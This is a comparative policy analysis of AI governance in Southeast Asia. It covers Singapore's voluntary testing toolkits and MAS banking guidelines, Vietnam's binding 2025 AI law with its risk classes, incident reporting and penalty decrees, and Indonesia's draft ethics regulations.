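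IMDA launched AI Verify, a testing toolkit, in 2022 and made it open source in 2023. It combines technical tests with a questionnaire in which staff describe how they manage the system and cite supporting documents. The two parts cover eleven principles, which overlap heavily with ASEAN's seven. The software tests three of them directly: fairness (whether results or errors differ between groups), robustness (whether the system still works when someone alters its inputs) and explainability (which inputs drive its results). For the others, such as accountability and human oversight, the company describes its own processes.

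The company runs the tests on its own computers, so it does not have to hand its model or data to the government. This removes an obvious reason to refuse to take part, but it also lets the company choose the test data and decide who sees the report. The report contains the test results and questionnaire answers. It does not give a pass or fail grade or certify that the system is safe.

The loan tool approved 82 per cent of salaried workers and 57 per cent of market traders. A fairness test would record that 25-point gap, provided that the bank had recorded occupation and thought to compare the two groups. The bank could then file the result and keep using the tool, as it could with ASEAN's template.

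The original toolkit suits systems like this one, which sort people or objects into categories. Language-model applications need different tests because their output is open-ended. Such an application is a model plus whatever the deployer adds, such as instructions, a store of documents and filters. In 2025, IMDA put out for consultation a Starter Kit for testing these applications. It covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data, and prompts that override the application's instructions. Project Moonshot, another free toolkit, lets testers run benchmarks and red-teaming prompts.

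Testers send the prompts to the finished application and score its replies. This is better for a hospital than relying on the developer's published scores, because a model that performs well on its own may give dangerous advice when connected to an outdated drug list. The hospital can run the tests itself or hire a specialist firm. IMDA has piloted testing by specialist firms, and Singapore has also led joint tests of models in several languages.

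A poor test result has no consequence by itself. In February 2026 an MP, Cai Yinzhou, asked how the ministry would audit AI models available in Singapore for compliance with the Model Framework. MDDI (2026) described no audit in its reply, which said that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing and pointed to the framework, AI Verify and the country's online safety rules.

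Immature testing standards are a good reason not to set a pass mark. A mark that is too low would give bad systems government approval, and developers would soon learn to train their systems for the test. But immaturity is a poor reason to let companies keep every result private. Companies can withhold embarrassing results, so the published reports will tend to make systems look better than they are. A bad report has consequences only if someone else asks for it, such as a hospital's purchasing department, a judge or a bank inspector.

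### How MAS supervises banks' use of AI

In 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published a set of good practices. Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, describes them as non-binding guidance that sets out what MAS expects to see when it inspects banks. A bank that follows the guidance has to know what its AI systems do, test them before and after launch, ask suppliers to report changes to their models, and keep records for MAS.

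MAS then extended its expectations from a few large banks to the whole financial sector. The dates come mainly from Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | MAS reviews selected banks and publishes good practices |
| 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026 | MAS consults on draft guidelines for all financial institutions |
| 20 March 2026 | MAS publishes a toolkit developed with 24 banks, insurers and other organisations |
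| 7 October 2026 | MAS issues the final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management |
| 7 October 2027 | Expectations on oversight and risk management systems take effect |
| 7 October 2028 | Expectations on life-cycle controls and capability take effect |

The October 2026 guidelines are final but not yet in effect. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that boards and senior managers should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, which includes setting how much risk the institution will accept. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the other main expectations: managing risks across the AI life cycle and from third-party AI, and applying the guidelines in proportion to the risk.

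Under the draft, institutions would keep an up-to-date inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, according to TechNode Global. A bank needs the inventory because it cannot test a tool that its risk department does not know about. Institutions would then apply controls that match the ratings, including evaluation and testing, human oversight, monitoring, and change management, which means checking a system again when someone alters it.

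The draft grouped testing and monitoring under life-cycle controls. If MAS kept that grouping, the expectations most likely to change how a model treats customers will apply last, in October 2028. One argument for this order is that a bank needs an inventory before it can decide which tools need the most testing, but two years is a long time in AI. MAS also plans to consult the sector in 2027 on whether it needs more guidance for AI agents, which some banks will already have been using for some time.

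The toolkit should give financial firms some guidance while they wait. It includes a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice and covers traditional AI, generative AI and agents, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). Financial firms helped write it, so the advice is probably workable, but they are also unlikely to recommend controls they would not want to pay for.

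MAS cannot fine a bank for departing from its good practices, but it can apply pressure through ordinary supervision. Kashyap explains that MAS can assess how closely each bank follows the published expectations, use this to build a risk profile, and scrutinize some banks further.

If MAS inspectors visit the bank with the loan tool and find that nobody has tested it since its launch, they can record the weakness, ask who will fix it and by when, and come back to check. The bank's directors then have a written finding against them from the authority that licenses the bank. If they do nothing, they can expect more inspections and harder questions about everything else, which costs the bank far more than a bias test. If too many banks ignore an expectation, MAS can also replace it with a binding notice.

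This arrangement also gives MAS some influence over foreign developers. Institutions are accountable for AI used in their services, even when third parties developed or operate it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The bank therefore has reason to demand the developer's test results and known limitations. Kashyap recommends that it also secure notice of updates, a deadline for reporting incidents, cooperation with inspections and a right to suspend use. If the developer refuses, the bank can do more of its own testing, use the model for fewer tasks, or decline to use it.

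It is a persuasive account of how soft law can become nearly compulsory, but it describes powers and incentives and does not establish how often inspectors have made a bank withdraw or repair a model. Supervisors usually keep such findings confidential, partly to avoid alarming depositors, so outsiders will find it hard to measure the effect of MAS's published expectations.

### The laws that already bind AI services

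Outside finance, the government mainly answers calls for an AI law by pointing to existing laws that apply. In July 2026 an MP, Alex Yeo, asked at what thresholds high-risk uses of AI would warrant regulation, and whether the government would require human oversight of fully automated decisions such as hiring. MDDI (2026) gave three factors: how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It set no thresholds and made no commitment on human oversight.

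Data protection law has the widest reach, because so many AI systems handle personal data. The Personal Data Protection Act binds private organisations in every industry, and the Personal Data Protection Commission can order corrections and impose fines. In July 2026 the commission issued guidelines on generative AI. Organisations could previously rely on broad privacy notices about purposes such as product development, but they will now need to tell consumers explicitly when they use personal data to train or improve generative AI (Techgoondu, *Singapore sets AI specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules*, 2026). They can choose how to do this, for instance through a notice in an app or a dedicated web page.

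GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?* describes the same guidelines as advisory. The two accounts are compatible because the guidelines carry no penalty but indicate how the commission is likely to interpret an Act that does, so a company that ignores them takes a legal risk. Notifying people matters more when their data is used in a model than when it is held in an ordinary database, because it may be difficult to remove or correct once it is part of the model. A company can handle personal data properly and still release an unsafe system, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice.

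Other laws target particular harms. The Online Criminal Harms Act lets the police prevent and disrupt scams, including those that use AI. An amendment to the elections law prohibits certain digitally generated or manipulated content about candidates, and MDDI cites it as a case where the government acted after judging existing measures inadequate. Ministers also point to the Broadcasting Act and the Codes of Practice for Online Safety. According to Conventus Law, the newer Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act provides for an Online Safety Commission to deal with harms including AI-enabled harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

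These laws do carry penalties or enforceable orders. Most cover how people use AI or what content reaches the public, and they apply once harm has happened or is close. A fraudster who clones a voice to steal from a pensioner commits a crime whatever software was involved. It is much less clear that any of these laws requires the company behind the tool to test whether fraudsters can easily misuse it.

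MDDI says that employers using AI tools must still follow the fair employment requirements of the Workplace Fairness Act, but in July 2026 it was still calling the Act "upcoming". Once the Act applies, employers will not be able to excuse discrimination by blaming the software. But rejected applicants will often not know that software was involved, and they cannot see the employer's figures for other applicants, so bias for which the employer is legally responsible may go undetected.

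The health ministry has updated its AI guidelines, which work alongside hospital licensing much as MAS's guidance works alongside bank licensing. MDDI describes sector guidelines as perhaps "not for compliance at the outset", but a source of useful feedback for agencies considering future policies. On this view, voluntary guidance is partly an experiment, but regulators will learn little from it unless companies report what they tried and what went wrong, which the frameworks do not require them to do.

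### Can existing law do the work of an AI act?

Han-Wei Liu, a law professor at Singapore Management University, gives the best general defence of this arrangement. Liu calls it the "adjacent-law model", in which the government keeps revising its governance frameworks and combines them with existing general and sectoral legislation. The abstract of Liu's article *Global Norms, Diverse Paths* compares Singapore with Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia. Solum (2026) reproduces the abstract in *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* and recommends the article.

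Liu argues that having a dedicated AI act is not a reliable measure of a country's capacity to govern AI. A country "may credibly govern AI risks" through existing law if it has dense general and sectoral rules, technically capable regulators and enough institutional capacity. An old banking law enforced by good inspectors may achieve more than an AI act with no inspectors. Relying on existing law also makes it easier to adapt as the technology changes, whereas detailed duties written for chatbots in 2023 would now be hard to apply to agents.

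*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, by Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), compares countries by their whole portfolio of laws, institutions and guidance because looking only at the best-known document can hide both strengths and gaps. It also notes that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than legislation but carries no penalty for ignoring it. Singapore's agent framework fits that description well. The paper assesses policies as written and does not estimate enforcement or outcomes, so it cannot show whether Singapore's portfolio works.

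Banking best supports Liu's argument. It has a licensing law, an expert regulator, published expectations and on-site inspections. Under an AI act, the loan bank might face a larger penalty, but MAS would probably still be the authority questioning it. These conditions are also hard to meet. On the rule-of-law figures that Fong collected, few ASEAN members come close to Singapore, so the success of its banking supervision would be weak grounds for a poorer member to go without an AI law.

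Even within Singapore, the conditions do not hold equally everywhere.

**Uses without a sector regulator.** If a small company sells a companion chatbot, an app that people talk to as a friend, no authority like MAS licenses it, expects to see test results or visits to ask how the chatbot responds when a user talks about suicide. Data protection law governs what the company does with the conversations. Consumer law may apply if it advertises falsely, and online safety law may apply to some of the content. IMDA encourages it to publish an info card. A company that never tests how its chatbot responds to talk of suicide may well break no rule, perhaps even if someone gets hurt.

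Liu could reply that the government can fill such gaps one at a time, as it did for election deepfakes. That worked for elections because the harm was easy to foresee, there was a deadline, and politicians were personally worried. Gradual harm to scattered users is harder to notice. The government's third factor is whether existing measures are effective, and judging that requires evidence these companies have no duty to collect. In September 2026 Cassandra Lee, another MP, asked whether the government would make basic disclosures mandatory for sensitive uses involving healthcare, children or personal data. MDDI (2026) called the chatbot guidelines a voluntary baseline and referred back to its factors from July. It also referred an MP to the July answer in a separate reply on AI agents.

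A general AI act could create a single testing duty and a single complaints office covering every industry, so that users' protection would not depend on whether they were dealing with a bank. It would not automatically solve the problem, because someone would still have to decide whether companion chatbots count as high-risk, and the new authority would need staff to inspect them.

MAS can reach the developer of a bank's loan tool through the bank, which it licenses. When a consumer in Singapore opens a foreign chatbot directly, there is no licensed local company to go through. The developer is then also the deployer, and IMDA encourages but does not require it to use the info card. Singapore has some influence over foreign developers because many large technology companies have regional offices there and Google and Meta took part in the consultation on the data protection guidelines. It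 lacks this influence over developers with no presence in the country.

The online safety laws may let authorities act against harmful content from abroad, but removing a fake image does not make the developer fix the model that produced it. An AI act would face the same difficulty with a company beyond the reach of Singapore's courts, although it could require foreign developers to appoint a local representative whom the authorities could contact. This objection is therefore weaker against Liu's argument than the one about missing regulators, because it applies to new statutes as well as existing ones.

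The government seems less settled on its approach than its parliamentary replies suggest. In October 2026 it was considering more protection for high-risk uses as systems grow more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that in November Senior Minister of State Jasmin Lau told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners to develop safeguards and standards for agents.

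Teo went furthest in September, saying that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). Teo spoke of layers of safeguards and standards that give people the confidence to use the technology. In aviation, many of those layers are compulsory. An airline cannot fly passengers in an aircraft without a certificate of airworthiness, and it must report serious incidents even when nobody is hurt. A similar regime for AI would require developers to pass tests and disclose failures. Singapore currently requires neither for AI systems in general.

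## Vietnam: a binding AI law

Vietnam requires some measures that Singapore only encourages. Since 1 March 2026, its Law on Artificial Intelligence (No. 134/2025/QH15) has required companies to assess new high-risk AI systems before launch, notify a ministry about them and report serious incidents, although some details came months later. The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December 2025 with 429 of 434 deputies in favour, according to Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025).

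The law has only 35 articles, and the government filled in much of the detail later. Decree 142, in force since 1 May 2026, explains how to classify systems, notify the ministry, label content and report incidents. Decision 33, in force since 15 August, lists the systems that count as high-risk.

### Who classifies a system, and how

Vietnam's AI law separates "developer" from "provider", terms that many laws use for the same company. In the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a developer designs, trains or fine-tunes a model or system, while a provider puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, regardless of who built it.

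Most of the duties fall on providers. If a start-up in Hanoi builds a tutoring app on an American company's model and sells it under its own brand, the start-up is the provider. The American company must help to fix serious incidents, but it does not have to classify or assess the app. According to index.vn, providers under Decree 142 classify AI systems rather than models, except where a model is a component of a particular system. A general-purpose model therefore has no risk class of its own. If a fault in the model affects thirty Vietnamese apps, each app's provider may have to discover it separately.

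The law has three risk classes:

- **High risk:** the system could significantly harm people's lives, health, rights or interests, or the public interest or national security.
- **Medium risk:** the system could confuse, influence or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI or looking at AI-generated content.
- **Low risk:** everything else.

The provider assigns a system's risk class before launch. A deployer inherits that class, but must work with the provider to reclassify the system if the deployer's changes create new or higher risks. For medium- and high-risk systems, but not low-risk ones, the provider must also prepare a classification dossier and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology.

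Providers have a reason to understate their systems' risk. High-risk systems face periodic inspections and medium-risk ones face reporting and random checks, while the authorities examine low-risk systems mainly after an incident or complaint. A provider that wrongly classifies its system as low-risk therefore avoids notifying the ministry and faces the fewest inspections. The ministry can order reclassification or suspend the system only if it discovers the error.

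Decision 33 lists 46 high-risk AI systems, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). Transport accounts for 31 of them, according to *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026) in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. The other 15 are in education, healthcare, banking, litigation, and ethnic and religious affairs. They include surgical robots, software that automatically marks and ranks students, and systems that automatically decide whether to grant credit.

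If "automatically" is read literally, the imaginary bank's loan tool is not on the list, because a loan officer makes every final decision, however hurriedly. Decree 142 also excludes certain internal-use and office-support systems from the higher classes. The ministry might still treat the tool as high-risk because of the harm it could do, but how it would handle such a case is unknown.

### Prohibited uses and labels

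Most of the law's prohibitions concern what people use AI for. People may not use simulated people or events to deceive the public deliberately and systematically in ways that cause serious harm. They also may not exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children, elderly people or ethnic minorities to harm them. The law bans false content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety. Other prohibitions protect safeguards, for example by banning people from disabling human oversight or removing compulsory labels.

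A harmful purpose is harder to prove than a missing label. For example, a companion chatbot that keeps lonely teenagers talking late into the night may harm them even if its makers only wanted more subscribers.

Providers must design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, and must put a machine-readable mark, such as metadata or a digital signature, in AI-generated audio, images and video. Deployers must tell the public when AI-generated content could mislead people about real persons or events, and must clearly label imitations of a real person's face or voice. Films and works of art can carry the label in a way that does not spoil them.

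The law does not require the machine-readable mark for text. A newspaper that publishes a misleading AI-written article must disclose that AI wrote it, but the chatbot's provider does not have to make the text detectable.

### Duties for high-risk systems

The law divides the work on high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer.

| Practice | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Keep technical files and logs, and give authorities what they need for inspections | Explain to authorities how it runs the system and controls the risks |
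| Testing | Manage the quality of training and testing data, and complete a conformity assessment before launch | Follow any technical standards that apply |
| Monitoring | Review the risks regularly and after significant changes | Monitor the system and keep it to its intended purpose |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it and intervene | Make sure that people can still intervene during use |
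| Serious incidents | Fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities | Record and report the incident, and help to fix the problem |

Testing is the least developed of these practices. Before a system is used, a conformity assessment checks whether it meets legal requirements. Vietnam's requirements mostly concern how the provider manages risks, data and records. They do not set a pass mark or require a test in Vietnamese.

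Suppose the bank replaces its tool with one that grants loans automatically but has the same gap in approvals between salaried workers and market traders. A careful assessor should question the training data, but the law does not specify how large a gap is acceptable. Technical standards could set a limit later, and assessments would then have to follow them. In June 2026, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* listed guidance on assessment methods among the things still missing.

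The assessment partly overlaps with the template in ASEAN's 2024 Guide. The main difference is that the law prohibits anyone from putting the system into service without completing the assessment, and makes it an offence to conceal information that companies are required to disclose.

Incident reporting applies to all AI systems, including low-risk ones. Tilleke & Gibbins explain that the duty covers deaths, serious effects on health, significant property damage, serious infringements of rights, and disruption to essential services. Providers and deployers must send a first report within 72 hours if the incident is urgent and within five working days otherwise. They must preserve the relevant logs and follow up within 15 days. The authorities can then order them to suspend, recall or reassess the system.

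This partly fills the gap that Singapore leaves on companion chatbots. If a user in Vietnam died after a chatbot encouraged suicide, the company would have to report the death. But the company can report the death only if it learns of it and connects it to the chatbot, and the law does not require companies to test in advance how a medium-risk chatbot responds to conversations about suicide.

The compensation rule may matter as much as the paperwork requirements. If a high-risk system causes damage even when everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim, and may then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. The exceptions are force majeure, emergencies and damage that is entirely the victim's fault. For example, a patient injured by a surgical robot would not have to prove that the hospital was careless. The hospital therefore has a financial reason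 to run its own tests on the robot and negotiate a good contract with the supplier, whatever the provider's assessment found.

### What a foreign provider has to do

Suppose a Californian company wants to sell that automatic loan tool to the bank under its own brand.

1. **Classify the tool.** Automatic credit decisions are on the list, so the tool is high-risk. The company prepares a dossier covering the tool's purpose, the people it affects, its main input data and its risk controls. It generally does not have to include source code, model parameters or raw training data, and it can use equivalent international documentation.
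2. **Put the safeguards in place.** These include a risk management system, data controls, technical files, logs and a way for people to intervene.
3. **Name a local contact point.** Every foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal point of contact in Vietnam.
4. **Find out who must assess the tool.** The Prime Minister decides which high-risk systems need certification by an outside body. If the tool is one of them, the company also needs a commercial presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam. If it is not, the company can assess the tool itself or hire an assessor.
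5. **Complete the assessment and notify the ministry.** The company submits the classification through a national online portal, which automatically issues an identification code and a confirmation.
6. **Keep the tool in order after launch.** The company reviews the risks, keeps its records up to date, reports serious incidents and repeats the assessment after significant changes.

The confirmation is automatic, so it does not show that an official has read the dossier or approved the tool. If the company also assessed the tool itself, the first outsider to examine it may be the bank, or an inspector after launch.

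If the company ignores the rules, the authorities can still pressure it through the bank, as Kashyap points out. MAS can do the same in Singapore.

The law is less clear about foreign services that people in Vietnam open directly. An October 2025 draft, Quốc hội's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), covered AI activities in Vietnam and those affecting users there. The final law refers only to activities "in Viet Nam" and to foreign organisations that take part in them. A company with no office or contracted customers in Vietnam could argue that its activities take place elsewhere. Decree 142 does not settle when foreign providers need a representative, and Tilleke & Gibbins see this as an uncertainty for cross-border services.

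### Which duties apply in December 2026

The law gives most systems that were already operating when it took effect 12 months to comply, until 1 March 2027. Those in healthcare, education and finance have 18 months, until 1 September 2027. Decision 33 has a similar timetable for systems operating before 15 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The two documents appear to have the following combined effect.

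| When the system started operating | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Before 1 March 2026 | Compliance duties are not due until 1 March 2027, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance |
| From 1 March to 14 August 2026 | Labelling, incident reporting and other general duties apply. High-risk duties are not due until 1 March 2027, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and banking |
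| From 15 August 2026 | All duties apply, including conformity assessment before the launch of a high-risk system |

The extra time covers compliance duties, so the prohibitions probably apply to every system already. The authorities can also now order a company to suspend or shut down an older system if they decide it risks serious harm.

The timetable can treat identical products differently. A bank that started using an automatic loan tool in February 2026 has until September 2027 to meet the requirements, while a rival that launched the same tool in September 2026 needed a conformity assessment before making its first loan with it. Many of the AI systems that Vietnamese hospitals, schools and banks use in December 2026 probably predate the law and are still in their grace period. On a literal reading, even the duty to report serious incidents does not yet apply to them, although older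 laws may require a report.

The law also does not specify whether an existing system counts as new after a major update. The omission is awkward because a developer may replace the model behind an app several times in 18 months.

### The request for an 18-month moratorium

On 27 February 2026, two days before the law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association asked the Vietnamese government for an 18-month moratorium. The association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, argued that companies needed more time to comply, as Kashyap reports. A moratorium starting on 1 March would have ended on 1 September 2027, when the longest grace period ends. It would therefore have made no difference to older systems in healthcare, education and finance, and mainly helped companies launching new products.

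Later events strengthened the association's case. The government adopted Decree 142 two months after the law took effect, and published the high-risk list only in July. The portal opened on 28 August. In early June, Tilleke & Gibbins noted that the government had not announced a formal alternative to the portal, so for almost four months providers were required to notify the ministry but had no clear way to do it.

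Companies had some warning of the new rules. Consultation on the decree began on 9 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Classification criteria for high and medium risk AI in decree*. Three days later the software industry's trade association, BSA (2026), commented on drafts of both the decree and the high-risk list.

Kashyap accepts that governments may have good reasons to postpone deadlines, as the EU did when the technical standards for its AI Act were not ready, but argues against simply waiting. Banks and hospitals still have to obey consumer, data protection and licensing laws, and they can test their systems in the meantime. Kashyap wants someone other than the seller to check a system before it helps decide who gets a loan.

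A full moratorium would also have exempted new systems when problems are easiest to fix, before anyone depends on them. The association's objection is much stronger against conformity assessment, which is hard to do well without agreed methods, than against requirements to report a death or tell people they are talking to a machine. Delaying only conformity assessment would have dealt with much of the problem. Decision 33's timetable partly does this by giving systems launched before mid-August more time to meet the high-risk duties.

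### Penalties and the record so far

The Ministry of Science and Technology is the lead authority, and other ministries and provincial governments supervise AI within their own areas. Inspectors can demand technical files, system logs and training data. Offenders may face administrative sanctions or criminal prosecution and may have to pay compensation, but the law leaves it to the government to set fines.

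The government has since issued several penalty decrees that could affect AI companies:

- **Decree 330**, in force since 19 August 2026, sets penalties for breaches of cybersecurity and personal data law, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* (2026). It can apply to an AI company that mishandles personal data.
- **Decree 401** takes effect on 22 December 2026 and covers the digital technology industry. The maximum fine is 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million dong, roughly US$7,500, for organisations, as the government's newspaper reports in Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026).
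- **Decree 415** covers science and technology, including breaches of the rules for controlled trials of new technology, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Quy định về xử phạt vi phạm quy định trong cơ chế* (2026).

It is unclear whether Decree 401 covers breaches of the AI law. The AI law removed the chapter on AI from the Law on Digital Technology Industry, which suggests that the government may handle AI offences separately. *Làm giả hồ sơ để hưởng ưu đãi công nghệ số* (Hạ Chi, 2026) links the decree's heaviest fines to companies that give false information to obtain incentives, so those fines seem aimed at a different problem.

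In early December 2026, a company that skipped a conformity assessment therefore risked suspension and compensation claims, but it was unclear whether it also risked a fine. Even if Decree 401 applies, a US$7,500 fine is trivial for a large foreign developer. Losing access to the Vietnamese market would cost far more, so suspension is probably the stronger threat.

The ministry's portal accepts classifications, incident reports and applications for controlled trials. The authorities are also supposed to publish assessment results and sanctions there, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026). As of early December, there were no known inspections, suspensions or fines under the AI law, and no published count of registered systems.

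This record is too limited to show whether the law works. The ministry may have found few problems, may not have started looking, or may be waiting for the grace periods to end. Without a count of registered systems, outsiders cannot tell whether providers are notifying the ministry at all, let alone classifying their systems honestly. No case has been completed, so nobody knows how inspectors judge an assessment or whether they would suspend a popular foreign chatbot. The ministry could answer some of these questions with little effort by publishing monthly totals from the portal for each risk class.

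### How much the state can decide for itself

Articles 9 to 14, which cover risk classes, labelling, incidents, conformity assessment and high-risk systems, all leave details to the government. The Prime Minister can change the high-risk list without a new vote in the National Assembly. This makes it easier to keep up with the technology but harder for companies to predict their obligations. In February, Baker McKenzie (2026) noted many vague points that the government needed to clarify.

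The ban on false content is the most worrying example. It applies to content that could seriously harm national security, public order or social safety, so officials can act before any harm occurs. That may help them stop a fake evacuation order, but in a one-party state they could also use the ban against political satire. In May 2026, the Ministry of Public Security proposed stricter penalties for creating and spreading false content with AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news* (2026).

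The law does not cover AI activities solely for defence, security or cipher purposes. A company selling software to schools may therefore face more scrutiny under the law than a security agency running a surveillance system.

Companies can leave raw training data out of the classification dossier, but inspectors can demand training data later. The law requires officials to keep such information confidential and to limit their requests to what is necessary and proportionate. Authorities must publish inspection findings and sanctions as the law provides, and state agencies that operate high-risk systems must prepare an impact assessment and publish the parts that are not secret. These rules limit official power, but their value depends on whether a company or citizen can successfully challenge an official who ignores them.

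The lead ministry also has two jobs that may conflict. Besides supervising AI, it will set up a national AI development fund, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*. It could have to inspect a Vietnamese company that the fund supports.

### The EU, ASEAN and industrial policy

The EU's influence on the law is well documented. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes many of the law's concepts as "lifted" from the EU AI Act. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* traces the high-risk safeguards to EU and South Korean models, and compares the measures to promote AI with Japan's. The law also includes conformity assessments and authorised representatives, which are fairly distinctive features of EU product law and were probably borrowed from it.

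Vietnam adapted the EU's model rather than simply copying it. In the abstract that Solum reproduces, Liu concludes that Vietnam fitted shared concepts to its own legal traditions and priorities, and that it treats AI legislation partly as development policy. The balance of the text supports this, with seven articles on classifying and managing risky systems and ten on infrastructure, domestic technology, skills and support for companies. Small firms can get help with the cost of conformity assessments, and certain important applications will have to run on national AI infrastructure.

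Domestic politics also explains why the government wanted a law. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam's first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025) describes it as urgently needed to carry out resolutions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Lao Dong's *Artificial Intelligence Law helps Vietnam enter the race to master technology* mentions dependence on foreign technology among the risks that were hard to control without a law.

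There is much less evidence that ASEAN's guides shaped the law, which does not mention them. Its principles, such as fairness, transparency and human oversight, resemble those of the 2024 Guide, but Vietnam could equally have taken them from the OECD and UNESCO texts that the guide draws on. The law does not include the guide's more distinctive method of matching human involvement to risk. ASEAN's advice could still be included in the national AI ethics framework, which the law requires the science minister to issue. Organisations will be encouraged, but not required, to follow that framework.

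## Indonesia and Thailand: draft rules and existing powers

Indonesia and Thailand fall between Singapore and Vietnam. Both have published voluntary guidance and drafted binding AI rules, but neither appears to have brought those rules into force as of early December 2026. For now, their authorities rely on older laws. Indonesian authorities can use these laws to block a service fairly easily, but have a much harder time finding out whether it is safe.

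### From a circular to two draft regulations

In December 2023, Indonesia's communications ministry issued Circular Letter No. 9 on AI ethics, which contains nine principles, including inclusivity, transparency, accountability and the protection of personal data. A ministerial circular gives advice or instructions and is not a form of legislation in Indonesia's legal hierarchy, so a company did not break the law by ignoring this one.

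The ministry, since renamed the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, then began work to give the principles more force. It planned two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and one on a national AI roadmap for 2026 to 2029.

Their progress has been hard to follow because the ministry has announced some milestones twice. It finished a draft of the roadmap in August 2025 and sent it to the State Secretariat, which handles texts for the president, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move* (2025). The minister, Meutya Hafid, hoped it would be issued in early 2026. In June 2026, Juwita's *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* reported that the ministry had submitted drafts of both regulations to the State Secretariat. A month later the ministry announced that the drafting was complete, according to Digital Policy Alert's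 *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting*. Yet at the end of October the government was still "formulating" the roadmap and the ethics guidelines, according to Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026).

There was no known announcement of a signature by early December, so both texts are probably still drafts. Officials may have reopened them after July, or the texts may still be in a queue.

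Parliament may now produce a third text. In November, Commission I, a House committee, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme, according to Putra's *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (2026). The committee's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, argued that Indonesia was falling behind neighbours such as Malaysia and Singapore, although neither has a general AI law. Bob Hasan, who chairs the House's legislation body, would consider the bill for the short-term list only if its academic paper, which sets out the case for it, was ready.

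Al Fiqri (2026) reported in *Baleg DPR-Pemerintah Sepakati 62 RUU Prioritas 2027, Ini Daftarnya* that Indonesia's legislation body and government agreed on 62 priority bills for 2027 on 25 November. By 8 December the list had grown to 64 bills and included AI, according to Liputan6's *64 RUU Masuk Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, dari AI sampai Pemilu* (2026). Listed bills get priority but aren't guaranteed a vote, and Indonesian bills often stay on the list for years.

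### The ethics draft

The version that lawyers have described in most detail is dated 27 January 2026. It has three risk classes but, unlike Vietnam's law, no medium-risk class. The table combines summaries from Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, and Makarim's *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026), an advisory by a Jakarta law firm.

| Risk class | Which systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
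| Unacceptable | Uses that threaten users' safety and human rights | Real-time facial recognition in public spaces without a legal basis; social scoring that decides who gets a service |
| High | Systems that use specific personal data, or that could significantly affect rights, safety, jobs, health, education or access to finance | Support for medical diagnosis; credit assessment |
| Low | Systems that pose little or no threat | A government chatbot that gives office hours; product recommendations in an online shop |

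"Specific personal data" includes health, biometric, genetic and financial data, criminal records and data about children. This makes the high-risk class very broad. A bank's chatbot that only reads out a customer's balance uses financial data, so it is high-risk on a literal reading. The imaginary bank's loan tool is more clearly high-risk, because credit assessment is one of the examples. The loan officer's final say, which might keep the tool off Vietnam's list, does not seem to exempt it here.

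A companion chatbot for adults is harder to classify. It may seriously affect a lonely user's safety, but its developer could easily describe it as entertainment and call it low-risk.

The draft applies to almost everyone involved with AI, including data providers, developers, system providers, operators, ministries and users. Makarim lists eight aspects that companies' safeguards must cover, such as avoiding harm, fairness, reliability and human control. These are mostly general aims, so an outsider could check whether a company had a written policy on fairness, but not whether the policy was good enough.

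The monitoring provisions are more specific:

- **Self-assessment.** Companies assess their own systems for bias, accountability, privacy and social risks.
- **Incident reporting.** A ministry or agency can receive complaints and pass them to the company to deal with.
- **Sector reporting.** Ministries report regularly on AI in the industries they supervise.
- **An integrated monitoring system.** The responsible ministry will build and run it, but the draft contains no technical details.

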